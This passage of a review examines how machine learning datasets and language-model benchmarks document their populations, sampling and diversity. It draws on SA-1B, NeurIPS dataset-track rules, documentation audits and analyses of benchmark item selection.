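| *Entropy by region* | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| High-income countries | 54.0% | 89.1% | 87.5% |
| Middle-income countries | 45.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
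| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| *Entropy by income* | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

SA-1B is much more diverse than its predecessors by income but slightly less diverse by region, because Europe now dominates in place of North America and Africa's share is a little below its share in COCO. A count by country might favour SA-1B again, since it has more than 1,000 images from most countries. The comparison is rough because Kirillov and colleagues could find locations for only 24% of COCO's training images and 18% of those in Open Images. They acknowledge that all three datasets underrepresent Africa and low-income countries, but do not say which population they use as the standard.

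The datasheet describes the supplier only as a third-party photo company. Asked whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and represents it, the team answered that the dataset contains all the images they licensed, which doesn't explain how those 11 million were chosen. Zhao and colleagues add that the photographers' instructions are unknown, so a reader can't tell whether the variety of objects came from deliberate sampling or simply from the large number of pictures. They would also have liked a check that objects from different regions look different.

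The country figures depend on captions that came with the photographs. Kirillov and colleagues used a program to pick out place names and match each one to every country, province and city with that name. They then assigned one country per caption, trying matching countries first, then provinces, then cities. They warn that "Georgia" may mean the country or the American state, and with this order a caption naming Atlanta, Georgia, would presumably count towards the country. Outsiders cannot measure the error, because the team cannot publish the captions under its agreement with the supplier and did not release the inferred locations.

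Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, tested how well such methods work on other captions. On 5,000 web captions they had labelled by hand, a program of the same general type had a precision of 0.76 (the share of its country labels that were right) and a recall of 0.57 (the share of true countries that it found). On 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about places in ten countries with small economies, including Botswana and Tajikistan, precision fell to 0.49 and recall to 0.21. SA-1B's captions are probably tidier than either set, but if the errors follow the same pattern, the African share in the table could be quite wrong. A large language model with access to a database of place names did far better on the same ten countries, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.91.

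Better software doesn't help when a caption names no place. Basu and colleagues found no usable location in 55% to 58% of the English captions in three large image collections. In one collection, 20% of captions that mention flags had no usable location, compared with 83% of those that mention kitchens, so a count by country over-represents some kinds of picture. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), an audit of five image collections, uses a similar method and stresses that it measures which places the text mentions, which may differ from where the photographs or the contributors come from. Zhao and colleagues point out that even a correct country label conceals differences within the country.

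### Whether scale produces diversity

Zhao and colleagues argue that a large dataset is not automatically varied, and that authors have to define variety, collect for it and check it. They accept that this work may slow the growth of datasets. The most common objection to measuring variety is that a large enough dataset will have it anyway. Zhao and colleagues quote the JHU-CROWD team, who wrote that having so many images (4,250) "results in increased diversity" in crowd sizes, backgrounds and scenarios.

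Both sides are partly right, depending on whether the source contains the rare cases. If a kind of image makes up a share p of a source, a random sample of n images contains none of that kind with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a kind that makes up one image in 1,000, this probability is 37% with 1,000 images and about 1 in 22,000 with 10,000. Scale therefore works well for rare cases that are present in the source. If the source excludes a kind of image, p is zero and a sample of any size will miss it.

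Collecting more data in the same way also leaves the proportions unchanged. With twice as many images, JHU-CROWD++ would have about 260 in rain instead of 130, but rain would still be about 3% of the total. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, explain this with two terms from ecology. Richness is the number of species or categories, which more data generally increases or at least doesn't reduce. Evenness is the balance between them, which more data may leave unchanged or make worse.

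In SA-1B, 2.8% of the images come from Africa. These 300,000 images have 28 million masks, about ten times as many as any earlier dataset had in total. For training a model to outline objects in African street scenes, the number of masks may matter more than the percentage.

Basu and colleagues tested whether countries with more images also have more varied ones. They used the Vendi Score, which is close to 1 when all items in a set are alike and equals the number of items when all are completely different. Across 20 subjects such as houses and roads, the rank correlation between a country's number of images and their variety averaged 0.54 in one collection and 0.67 in another. Countries with more images usually had more variety, but there were many exceptions. Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety, since most of Norway's images showed mountains, scenic views and bridges.

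Making a dataset larger can also cause harm. Zhao and colleagues cite research that found more offensive content in larger datasets, and Andrews told AIhub that adding data may add new misleading patterns along with new kinds of content.

### The cost of documentation and the choice of definition

Documentation takes time, and Zhao and colleagues concede that research communities undervalue it. Many widely used older datasets have little or no documentation, so someone would have to write it now. Zhao and colleagues argue that the incentives should change, and they point to new venues for data work such as the NeurIPS dataset track. Better incentives would not reduce the work, but some of it is much easier than the rest. Stating where and when the data were collected takes almost no effort for a team that kept records, while collecting the data again or testing models across datasets can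 take a lot. An author with little time could reasonably report the place and time of collection and say that the more demanding work has not been done.

Definitions also differ by task, and a single standard may not fit both traffic signs and novels. The reviewers let each team use its own definition but ask it to state that definition, choose the few variables that matter for the task and explain why it left out other plausible ones. Even "writing style" can mean genre, narrative elements or the length and readability of a passage. Because teams choose their own definitions, two well-documented datasets may still be impossible to compare, as with the weather categories. Definitions also change over time. The US Census has revised its racial categories over the years, and datasets that borrow them reflect the categories in use at the time.

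### Diversity scores since the review

Later researchers have mostly used the review's framework rather than its count, and none appears to have coded a newer set of papers the same way. Nguyen and Ploeger agree that authors should define diversity, but object that the review covers building datasets more than measuring the result. The review does recommend comparing datasets on established scores, such as the Vendi Score, but follow-up work gives reasons for caution.

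Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, computed the Vendi Score for nine sets of handwritten digits, using three ways of describing an image numerically. The most diverse set was the thinned digits when they used raw pixels, the thickened digits when they used a description of edges, and a mixture of plain and swollen digits when they used features from a neural network. An author who reports a Vendi Score without the method of description therefore leaves out a choice that can change the ranking.

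They then trained models to detect a collapsed lung in 108,076 chest X-rays from one Spanish hospital, using all the images, only those of women, only those of men, or only those from one of two scanners. Most scores for the diversity of images or patient data had a rank correlation of 0.4 or less with the models' performance. A score for how far the training images differ from a reference set tracked performance more closely. These correlations are very rough because they come from only five training sets.

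A radiology resident they interviewed named scanners as the main source of variety, and models trained on one scanner did much worse. But adding the second scanner also led to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on incidental features of the images instead of signs of disease. The reviewers object to the 48.5% of authors who rely on performance because a change to the training data can improve performance while also introducing shortcuts like these.

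Text researchers have similar trouble. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and Melnik, 2025) found that almost none of more than 300 papers used measures of balance alone. *PLDiv* (2026), which presents a newer score, cautions that the score does not measure demographic representation and that biases in how the data are described can distort it. It recommends also analyzing subgroups separately.

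## What the NeurIPS dataset track asks authors to document, and what they document

Zhao and colleagues wanted venues such as the NeurIPS dataset track to reward authors for documenting their data. The track has had documentation rules since it opened in 2021, and NeurIPS has added to them nearly every year, mostly about licences, file formats and hosting. The most direct questions about the population behind a dataset are in the datasheet, which is optional.

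### The datasheet and the paper checklist

Timnit Gebru and colleagues modelled the datasheet on the documents that accompany electronic components. One of its questions is whether the dataset contains every possible instance or a sample from a larger set. If it is a sample, the author has to name the larger set and say whether the sample represents it, then either describe the tests that support this or explain why the sample is not representative. Other questions cover the sampling strategy, the distribution of any subpopulations and the tasks the data should not be used for. Full answers would cover all five reporting items. For example, the developer of the Portuguese hate-speech detector could write that the larger set is all public posts from four countries in 2025, and that the sample does not represent it because it contains 500 posts from each country.

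Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, object that datasheet questions are open-ended and come without criteria for judging the answers. An author can answer "yes" to the question on representativeness without describing any test. NeurIPS also recommended other formats, including data statements, which describe the speakers and annotators behind a language dataset.

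Every NeurIPS paper must also include a checklist, which NeurIPS (2021) based partly on datasheets. The current version, in the formatting instructions from NeurIPS (2026), has 16 questions. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and justify each answer in a sentence or two. The organisers reject papers without a checklist before review, but a "no" with a good reason does not usually count against a paper.

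Two of the 16 questions relate to what data represent. Authors have to confirm that the claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's scope. Under the guidance, claims should also reflect how far the results can be expected to generalise. Authors also have to state whether they discuss limitations, such as having tested a method on only a few datasets, and NeurIPS instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. NeurIPS does not ask for a target population or a sampling frame in any of the questions.

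The plainest rule on representative data is in the Code of Ethics in the NeurIPS handbook (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors should assess and communicate how far their datasets are "representative of their intended population", and support claims of diverse or universal representation with evidence. The rule covers reused datasets as well as new ones. But the checklist has only one question about the code, which is whether the research conforms to all of it. Because a single "yes" covers privacy, copyright, fair wages and representative data, a reader can't tell whether the author considered how representative the data are.

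### Croissant and the rules of 2025 and 2026

Croissant is a standard format for describing a dataset so that software can load it automatically. Its core fields cover the dataset's name, licence, web address, files and structure, but not how the data relate to a population. An extension from MLCommons, an industry consortium, adds fields on responsible AI. According to the *Croissant RAI Specification*, MLCommons based several of these, including the fields on biases and limitations, on the documentation that the platform Hugging Face uses.

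The table combines the histories of the track's rules by Winata and colleagues and by Bhardwaj and colleagues with NeurIPS's own announcements.

| Year | New in the track's rules |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Documentation in a format of the authors' choice, a link to the data, and a plan for licensing, hosting and maintenance |
| 2022 | An explicit, valid licence and structured metadata |
| 2023 | Disclosure of any use of large language models |
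| 2024 | Encouragement to supply a Croissant file |
| 2025 | A compulsory Croissant file and long-term hosting |
| 2026 | Compulsory responsible-AI fields in the Croissant file, and a new name for the track |

In 2024 many authors found Croissant files burdensome to make. By 2025 the main hosting platforms could generate the files automatically, and the track's chairs made them compulsory (Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, 2025, *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*). Under NeurIPS's *Instruction Guide* (2025), a paper could be rejected without review if its file was invalid or its data inaccessible. The NeurIPS (2025) call for papers did not mention the files' responsible-AI fields, which the platforms do not fill in.

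The NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets Track made responsible AI metadata fields compulsory in 2026. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced the change in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* on 4 May, two days before full papers were due, although the call for papers (NeurIPS, 2026) also asked for the fields. The hosting guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) list eight of them: limitations, biases, personal or sensitive information, use cases, social impact, whether the dataset contains synthetic data, source datasets, and how people or programs collected, cleaned and labelled the data. Omitting them can be grounds for rejection.

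Compared with the five reporting items, the official forms have different gaps.

| Reporting item | Datasheet (optional) | Paper checklist, 2026 | Responsible-AI fields, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population named | The larger set behind a sample | Only through the Code of Ethics | No separate field; the use-case field covers the real-world concept that the data represent |
| Source and selection rule given | Source and sampling strategy | No specific question | Source datasets, collection period, places covered, filtering steps |
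| Composition counted | Number of instances, distribution of subpopulations | No question | Groups with too much or too little representation |
| Match to the population checked | Tests of representativeness | Only through the Code of Ethics | Guidance for synthetic data only |
| Limits stated | Unsuitable tasks | Yes | Yes |

In the field on biases, authors have to state which groups their data over- or under-represent, and the answer depends on what they compare the data with. In the sample of 500 posts per country, Angola supplies 25% of the posts. It is over-represented if the target population is all Portuguese posts, of which Angolans write 1%. But if the developer wants to know whether the detector works equally well in each of the four countries, 25% is the right share. An author can fill in the field without stating which comparison applies.

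The guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, a tool for filling in the fields, does push authors to be specific. It discourages "the dataset may contain demographic bias" and suggests saying instead that annotators came mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, that most had higher education, and that their judgements of quality reflect this. In another example, a medical imaging benchmark that uses only European clinical data should come with a statement that its results do not generalise to other healthcare systems.

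Software first generates a report on whether each dataset's web address works and whether the core and responsible-AI fields are present. Reviewers then judge whether the content is adequate. Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, authors can fix small gaps during the discussion period but may lose their place in the review if they leave fields empty or use placeholder text. A vague but complete sentence would pass the software check, so whether it is accepted depends on the reviewer.

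### Other conferences and the REFORMS checklist

NeurIPS asks for more than most comparable venues. The best-practice questions from ICML (2024), another leading machine learning conference, also cover the scope of claims and the description of limitations. But Winata and colleagues found no requirement for a checklist or datasheet for dataset papers at ICML, the similar conference ICLR, or the three main computer vision conferences. The speech conference Interspeech has used a checklist since 2024 that covers nearly all of a dataset's composition, including the number of examples, the languages, the total length of the audio and the distribution of labels.

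ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language technology conferences, asks every author about limitations and advises them to consider how many datasets and languages they tested. One of those conferences, EMNLP, has published the answers as an appendix to each accepted paper since 2025, so readers can compare them with the paper (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). NeurIPS also publishes its checklists with the papers.

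REFORMS, a checklist that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024 for scientists who use machine learning, asks about populations more directly. Authors are asked to define the population their claim is about and to justify using their sample to support it. In the Portuguese example, the developer would have to write down the four countries and the year before reporting any accuracy figure. REFORMS is a recommendation, and NeurIPS authors do not have to complete it. It also concerns scientific claims more than dataset releases, and a dataset's later users may have quite different populations in mind.

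### Datasheets and sources in 238 papers

Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, read 238 track papers that introduced new data: all 73 from 2021, all 85 from 2022 and a random 80 of the 193 from 2023. Two of them developed categories using 30 papers, then coded the rest independently and cross-checked their labels from time to time. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard had counted 108 dataset papers in 2021, compared with 73 here. Wu and colleagues excluded papers that only contributed or compared benchmarks, which probably explains much of the difference.

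Wu and colleagues found datasheets for 48% of the papers from 2021, 62% from 2022 and 53% from 2023, or about 130 of the 238 papers they reviewed across the three years. They read every eligible paper from the first two years but only 80 of 193 from 2023, so only the 2023 figure has sampling error. Its 95% interval, adjusted for the share of papers sampled, runs from about 44% to 61%, so the fall from 62% is only just larger than chance would readily explain. They checked only the papers and their supplementary files, so they counted datasheets posted elsewhere as missing. They also didn't grade the answers, so the number of authors who wrote a useful answer on representativeness could be much smaller.

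How easily the reviewers could trace the data depended on where they came from. In 72 papers, the authors built their own way of collecting data, such as a web interface or a set of cameras, and generally described it in detail. In 136 papers (57%), they used data that someone else had already recorded, and in 120 of these the source was public. Descriptions of this existing data were often ambiguous. Authors wrote that they had "collected" or "exported" data without making clear whether they had downloaded a finished file, queried a database or scraped web pages, and some left out their criteria for selecting items by hand.

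These are gaps in the selection rule, the second of the five items. Suppose the Portuguese developer writes only "we collected 2,000 posts from two social networks". The posts could be a random draw from an archive, the first 2,000 results of a search for insults, or what remained after a filter removed short posts. These samples would contain very different shares of hateful posts, and a reader could not tell which one the paper used. Wu and colleagues don't count the papers with unclear filtering, so their finding shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

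They also looked for ethical disclosures, meaning any discussion of ethics, potential harm or broader impact, and found them in 96 papers (40%). Sampling bias was one of three recurring themes, along with privacy and misuse. Some authors acknowledged that their data came from a single hospital or region, or from a convenience sample of students. A few also advised users to diversify the data before training a model on them. At most 40% of papers therefore raised sampling bias as an ethical issue, but others may have discussed it as a technical limitation, which the reviewers would not necessarily have counted.

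### Grades for documentation

Bhardwaj and colleagues graded documentation on 18 elements in five groups: scope, ethics, the data pipeline, data quality and data management. Documentation passes on an element if it meets a minimum standard, and it can then meet a standard of excellence fully, partly or not at all. The team used 30 of its 60 datasets to develop and test the scheme. The main results come from the other 30, ten from each year from 2021 to 2023. Two reviewers graded each of these.

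Two reviewers judged each dataset on 18 elements, making 36 judgements per dataset. The best-documented dataset passed 86% of them, or 31, and the worst passed 39%, or 14. Every dataset failed the same two elements, which require a statement of how the authors' own backgrounds shaped the work and a figure for the environmental footprint. Without those two elements, 32 judgements remain and the range runs from 44% to 97%, which is wider than the published range.

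Representativeness belongs to the data quality group, with suitability, authenticity, reliability and structured documentation. It was hard to grade, and after the third round of testing the team rewrote the criteria for 13 elements and added guidance on how to interpret representativeness, authenticity and reliability. The paper's findings do not single out representativeness as a strength or a weakness. It is not one of the six elements that the team urges authors to improve, so it was probably among the 14 that met the minimum standard in more than half of the judgements.

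The minimum standard is easy to meet. For reliability, authors could pass by describing what their data showed, such as the videos that a set of screen captures came from. They could still fail the standard of excellence because nobody else could watch those videos to check the description. Only one of the 18 elements received full marks for excellence in more than half of the judgements. That element is probably not representativeness, since checking a sample against its population takes much more work than most of the other elements do.

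The reviewers agreed closely, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.90 per dataset, where 1 means perfect consistency. That is the reliability, R, of two reviewers' average score. The Spearman–Brown formula, r = R/(2 − R), gives about 0.82 for one reviewer working alone. The reviewers could also discuss disagreements and change their scores, which would have raised the figure, so a new team that applied the scheme without such discussions might agree less.

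The track's rules became stricter between 2021 and 2023, but the grades did not rise. The median share of elements passed per dataset was 78% in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. With ten datasets a year, this is weak evidence of a decline, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no improvement. They also report that the share of datasets with structured documentation, such as a datasheet, fell from 80% to 50%. Wu and colleagues, however, found datasheets in 48% of papers in 2021 and 53% in 2023. Wu's figures are the better guide to the trend in datasheets because they cover many more papers. Structured documentation also includes more than datasheets, which may explain some of the gap in 2021.

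Bhardwaj and colleagues propose that NeurIPS appoint a dedicated reviewer for dataset documentation. Grading took them about an hour per dataset in the later rounds. The track received 1,995 submissions in 2025, and NeurIPS reports that 84% of the accepted papers introduced new datasets. If the same share held for all submissions, two graders per dataset would need about 3,350 hours, or an hour and a quarter for each of the track's 2,680 reviewers. That workload is manageable, but finding enough people trained in data curation may be harder, which is one reason the team wants a specialist role.

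### Limits on generalisation, counted by a program

A review done by hand can cover a few hundred papers at most. To cover more, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, used a program built around a large language model. It extracted information from each full manuscript on a fixed list of topics, such as recommended uses, the source of the data and the people who labelled them. They ran it on 4,041 data papers (articles that describe a dataset) from the journals *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, and compared the results with 232 papers from the NeurIPS track.

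One topic was limits on generalisation, which the team defined as uses the authors advise against and limits on how far the data generalise. The program found such limits in 329 of the journal papers (8.14%) and 151 of the NeurIPS papers (65.08%).

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues recorded only whether a statement was present, however vague or incomplete. One of the journal papers, on muscle recordings for movement recognition, reports that two subjects with amputations had room for only ten electrodes and that three asked to stop early because of fatigue or pain, so users know which records to treat with care. A sentence such as "our data may not generalise to other settings" would count the same. Many limits also have little to do with a target population. The paper for one climate dataset advises against using it to study trends near the US border with Mexico or Canada, because many of the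 weather stations there did not operate for the whole period. So the share of NeurIPS papers that state limits about the population is presumably well below 65%.

Other reviews report lower figures for related questions. Zhao and colleagues found that only about a quarter of authors discussed drawbacks of their collection method. They asked a narrower question and read only the body of each paper, so their result doesn't contradict the 65% figure, which comes from a broader count.

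The program's mistakes could also distort the comparison. Suppose it finds a share s of the real statements and wrongly reports one in a share f of the papers that have none. If the true share of papers with a statement is p, the program reports

o = s·p + f·(1 − p)

If the detection rate s and the false-alarm rate f are the same for both groups of papers, the reported gap equals (s − f) times the true gap. Since s − f is at most 1, these errors make the gap look smaller than it is. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the reported 8.14% and 65.08% would correspond to true shares of about 4% and 80%. The journal figure is more sensitive to errors, because a false alarm in one paper out of 20 would account for more than half of it. Errors could create part of the gap only if their rates differed between the groups. They may well differ, since NeurIPS encourages authors to write a separate "Limitations"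 section, which is easy for a program to find.

### Whether the rules made the difference

NeurIPS authors have to answer a question about limitations, but the comparison cannot establish that this rule explains the 65%, because the two groups differ in much more than their rules. The most common topics in the journal sample were gene sequencing, medical imaging, and chemistry and physics, and only 16.5% of the papers concerned people. Machine learning researchers publish datasets so that others can train and test models on them, which makes generalisation an obvious concern. The journal sample also starts in 2015, while the NeurIPS track starts in 2021. In the journals, the share of papers with limits on generalisation grew from 3.3% in 2016 to 12.35% in 2022, so a comparison restricted to recent papers would show a smaller gap.

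A comparison within the journals gives better evidence, because the authors, subjects and dates are the same. In their submission guidelines, the journals explicitly ask authors to recommend uses and describe how they collected the data. The program found these in 97.2% and 97.4% of the papers, respectively. Authors rarely supplied the less prominent information, such as maintenance policies (0.42%) or, in papers about people, social concerns such as bias and privacy (12.35%). This suggests that authors provide what a venue asks for, though journals may also ask for what is easiest to provide. Authors need less thought to describe a procedure they have just carried out than to work out where their results will fail.

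Among the 238 NeurIPS track papers from 2021 to 2023, at most 45 (19%) had their data on one of the four platforms that NeurIPS now prefers (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Dataverse). More authors used a personal or laboratory website than any single platform. After NeurIPS made long-term hosting compulsory in 2025, more than 80% of accepted papers used one of the four. The growing popularity of Hugging Face probably accounts for part of the change, but a shift this large in two years is hard to explain without the rule.

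NeurIPS reports that few authors provided responsible-AI metadata in 2025, when it was still voluntary. Authors filled in the compulsory core fields much more often, though 11.9% of the files in first submissions had no licence information and 4.9% had no description of the dataset. NeurIPS concluded that authors needed clearer instructions and more checks at submission, and it made the responsible-AI fields compulsory in 2026. No published review appears to have examined the 2026 files yet. Comparing them with the 2025 files would show how much the requirement increased information about bias and limits, though graders would have to read the entries to judge their quality.

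Hosting is also easier to enforce than candid reporting about a sample, because software can test whether a link works, but a person has to read a statement about bias to judge it. In a survey after the 2025 conference, 11% of the 155 reviewers who responded had relied on the papers without inspecting the datasets directly. Those 155 were about 6% of the track's reviewers. If conscientious reviewers are more likely to answer surveys, the share of all reviewers who didn't inspect the data is higher.

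### Replacing checklists with scores

Winata and colleagues want conferences to replace yes-or-no questions with scores. They argue that reviewers who lack time or expertise judge a dataset by what is easy to see, such as its size or the number of languages, even though size doesn't show whether a dataset is sufficient for its purpose. Their scheme, DataRubrics, covers ten aspects of a dataset: its sources, annotators, novelty, creation, intended tasks, annotation guidelines, quality control, human languages, other languages such as chemical notation, and code. They scored 100 papers from the NeurIPS track by hand and used a language model to score papers from other conferences.

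Automated scoring would make it possible to check every submission, which hand grading has never done. Reviewers could not use it under current policy, because NeurIPS forbids them to use language models in the 2026 track, but conference organisers could run such a tool themselves. A score could expose a vague account of where the data came from, the weakness Wu and colleagues found in papers with existing sources. But none of the ten aspects covers how well a sample matches its target population. Winata and colleagues write that one must judge a dataset by its intended purpose, and a grader can do so only if the paper states that purpose and the population it concerns.

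## How language model benchmarks choose their test items

Somebody has to write many of the test items for language models or copy them from an exam, whereas patients and photographs exist whether or not anyone collects them. A benchmark's authors therefore have to define its population themselves. This population is the task space, all the items that could have been in the test. Bean and colleagues recorded how benchmark authors defined the task space in 445 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at three machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP).

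### Four ways to choose items

The reviewers asked how each benchmark's items relate to the task space, and they could select more than one answer.

| Sampling | What the authors do | Example | Used at all | Only method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Define a task space and deliberately pick items within it | News sources with differing opinions, to test how well a model combines them | 55.2% | 17.5% |
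| Criterion | Take items from a larger set by a fixed rule | Recent machine learning articles that passed a filter, turned into literature search questions | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | Define a task space and draw from it at random | Informal passages from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to test rewriting in academic prose | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| Convenience | Use items that are readily available | 12,342 questions from Chinese exams, to test knowledge and reasoning in Chinese | 39.3% or 27.0% | 12.3% |

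Targeted and criterion sampling can give good coverage. An author testing legal knowledge can list 20 kinds of legal question and write some of each, so readers know which kinds the test covers. The average score still depends on how many items the author wrote for each kind. Random sampling is the usual basis for estimating performance on a whole task space, but at most about one benchmark in six used it.

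A random sample of test items represents only the source it was drawn from, whether that is a web scrape or a set of existing benchmarks. Bean and colleagues published their classification of individual papers on Hugging Face. Of the first 40 papers in the preview, 12 are labelled "random", and 7 of those 12 reused items from other benchmarks. MINT, for example, draws 586 problems from eight existing benchmarks to test how models use tools and feedback.

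PlanBench also has the label "random", but it uses a program to generate planning problems about stacking blocks and moving goods. Its task space is limited to what the program can produce, so a high score is good evidence about other problems from the same program but much weaker evidence about planning a wedding or a factory shift. A reader who knows only that a sample is random can't tell a benchmark like MINT from one like PlanBench.

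The reviewers often disagreed about sampling. When two of them coded the same paper, their answers to this question overlapped by 37.8% on average. (If one chose "convenience" and the other chose "convenience" and "targeted", they shared one of two answers, or 50%.) Bean and colleagues counted an overlap above 30% as agreement when calculating kappa, which was 0.122 for this question and averaged 0.524 across all questions.

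A kappa of 0.122 with two possible outcomes, agree or disagree, means that the coders agreed on 56% of the papers, which fits 23 out of 41. On the other 18, they chose entirely different answers or shared at most one in four. They read the same papers with the same codebook, so many of the papers were probably unclear about how their items were chosen. The sampling shares in the table are rough estimates, and even a difference of ten percentage points between two of them may not mean much.

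### Two figures with two meanings

Bean and colleagues give inconsistent totals for how many benchmarks used convenience sampling. In their results, 12.3% of benchmarks used it exclusively and "another 27.0%" used it as part of their strategy, for a total of 39.3%. In their recommendations, the total is 27.0%, which would leave only 14.7% that combined it with another method.

The published coding suggests that the higher total, 39.3%, is more likely to be right than 27.0%. Of the 40 papers, 17 (42.5%) have the label "convenience", 8 of them with no other label. If the true share were 27.0%, a random draw of 40 papers would contain 17 or more only about one time in 40. But these 40 are not a random draw, and they differ from the full set in other ways. For instance, 35% of them used targeted sampling, compared with 55.2% overall. Settling the question would require counting every row of the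 published file.

The figures on reuse have a similar problem. In the results, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from existing benchmarks, and 38.2% used "human exams and other pre-existing sources". In the recommendations, 38.2% is the share that reused either benchmarks or human exams, but that share cannot be lower than the 42.6% that reused benchmarks. Among the 40 papers, 18 reused a benchmark, 21 reused a benchmark or an exam, and 13 used exams or records of real tasks, such as bug reports. The 38.2% therefore probably refers to exams and real tasks, and the share of benchmarks with some pre-existing material is well above 42.6%.

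The number of papers is also slightly uncertain. The review covers 445 papers, but the codebook's totals for whether experts agree on a definition of what the benchmark measures add up to 455. The 55.2% for targeted sampling matches 251 out of 455, while no whole number out of 445 gives that percentage. Some papers may have had two records. This changes any share by about one percentage point, much less than the coders' disagreements do.

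On a web page about the project, Bean and colleagues describe their sample too broadly, as "all 445 recent AI benchmarks in leading AI conferences". The sample includes only papers that matched their keywords and passed their screening, and it excludes benchmarks that require audio or video. In the paper, they acknowledge that they did not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

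### Inherited samples

A benchmark that reuses problems written for another purpose can distort claims about a model's ability. AIME, for example, is a calculator-free competition whose problems deliberately use easy numbers. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems with easy numbers and 50% of those with awkward ones. It scores 90% on AIME, and its developers announce that it solves nine in ten competition-level problems. An engineer whose problems have awkward numbers 80% of the time would see it solve 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. The AIME results can't be reweighted to estimate this figure, because they include no problems with awkward numbers.

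The easy numbers suited the original exam, which had a different purpose. Inherited samples like this are hard to spot because the items are well written, the source is respectable and no single question looks wrong.

Reusing items can also carry over the proportions of the datasets they came from. LawBench, a test of Chinese legal knowledge, has 20 tasks with 500 items each, most of them adapted from existing legal datasets. Its overall score weights every task equally. Equal weighting is reasonable for coverage, but lawyers presumably do not spend equal time on the 20 tasks, so the overall score does not estimate how much of a lawyer's work a model could do.

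Bean and colleagues recommend new items over reused ones. They say that authors who reuse items should state this, analyse the strengths and limits of the earlier dataset, explain their changes and compare scores on the old and new versions. They also point out that a small, well-chosen sample can support better conclusions than a large one and costs less to run.

Benchmark developers who write new items still need to limit their claims about what the items measure. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of newly written arithmetic word problems, generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They want more caution about its creators' claim that it also probes "informal reasoning", because solving the problems takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic. The items may represent school word problems quite well but still be a narrow sample of reasoning.

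### Evidence that a benchmark measures what it should

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is claimed to measure. In 53.4% of the papers, the coders found some evidence of it for the paper's own benchmark, but they accepted quite different things as evidence. For SWT-Bench, which tests whether models can write software tests, they accepted an acknowledgment that all the problems are in Python. For LINGOLY, a set of puzzles from linguistics olympiads, they accepted the finding that models did better on the puzzles that people also find easier. The 53.4% is therefore closer to the share of papers that addressed construct validity than the share that established it.

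According to the review, another 31.2% of benchmarks compared their results with a more realistic setting. In the codebook's totals, however, the coders answered "yes" to this question for only 23 benchmarks, about 5%. They recorded another 119 as realistic themselves, and the reported 31.2% matches the two groups combined. Whether a benchmark is realistic is also a matter of judgement. On the related question of how closely the task resembles a real use of the model, the coders' answers overlapped by only 31.7%, the lowest figure for any of the 30 questions.

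Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These mean little unless the authors say what task space the items come from.

Papers did better at defining what they were measuring. Of the papers, 78.2% gave a definition, and coders judged the claims consistent with its scope in 435 of 453 cases, with close agreement between coders (kappa = 0.854). The weak step is going from the definition to the items, which a reader cannot check without a selection rule. Bean and colleagues also found that about 72% of papers describe their items by topic, difficulty or similar features. This comes nearest to the third reporting item, a count of the composition, though a label such as "topic" in a file is less useful to a reader than a table of how many items each topic has.

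### Benchmark papers since 2024

The 445 papers are now a small part of the literature. *What Do We Expect from LLMs* (Wang, 2026) found 14,767 papers on the preprint server arXiv, submitted between January 2022 and August 2026, that introduce or substantially update a way of testing language models. Of these, 5,734 came from the first eight months of 2026, about 24 a day, compared with 3,284 in the same months of 2025 and 1,683 in those of 2024.

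Wang started from 1.15 million records, too many for any group of experts to read, and used a simple program to select about 15% of each month's papers by title, abstract and subject category. A language model then screened the abstracts and processed the full text of 16,376 papers. Wang checked 100 of the papers the model kept, and 99 qualified.

The true total could be up to about twice what Wang found, though the number of missed papers is probably far smaller than that implies. Wang also read 200 of the 980,323 papers that the first program had rejected, and none of them qualified. If about 1.5% of the rejected papers qualified, or roughly 14,600, a random 200 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

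Wang recorded seven features of each benchmark:

- the kind of system it tests, such as a model that answers questions or an agent that takes actions
- the subject area
- whether the tasks are fixed or interactive
- the type of input and output, such as text or images
- where the material came from
- who or what does the scoring
- the language of the tasks

None of the seven fields records the target population, the rule for selecting items, the composition, a comparison with the population or a statement of limits. The field on material comes closest, because it distinguishes content made by people or taken from the real world, content from language models, and content from other programs. But a benchmark of 500 court rulings picked at random would get the same code as one made from the first 500 rulings in a search. The mapping can therefore show that the number of benchmark papers has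 grown, but not whether their authors have become better at explaining what the items represent.

In 2022, 15.6% of the papers included test material generated by a language model. By 2024 the share was 49.5%, and it has stayed near half since then (51.3% for January to August 2026). Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of the papers they reviewed had items from language models. Their figure is not directly comparable with the others because the two collections cover different years and venues and the reviewers used different definitions.

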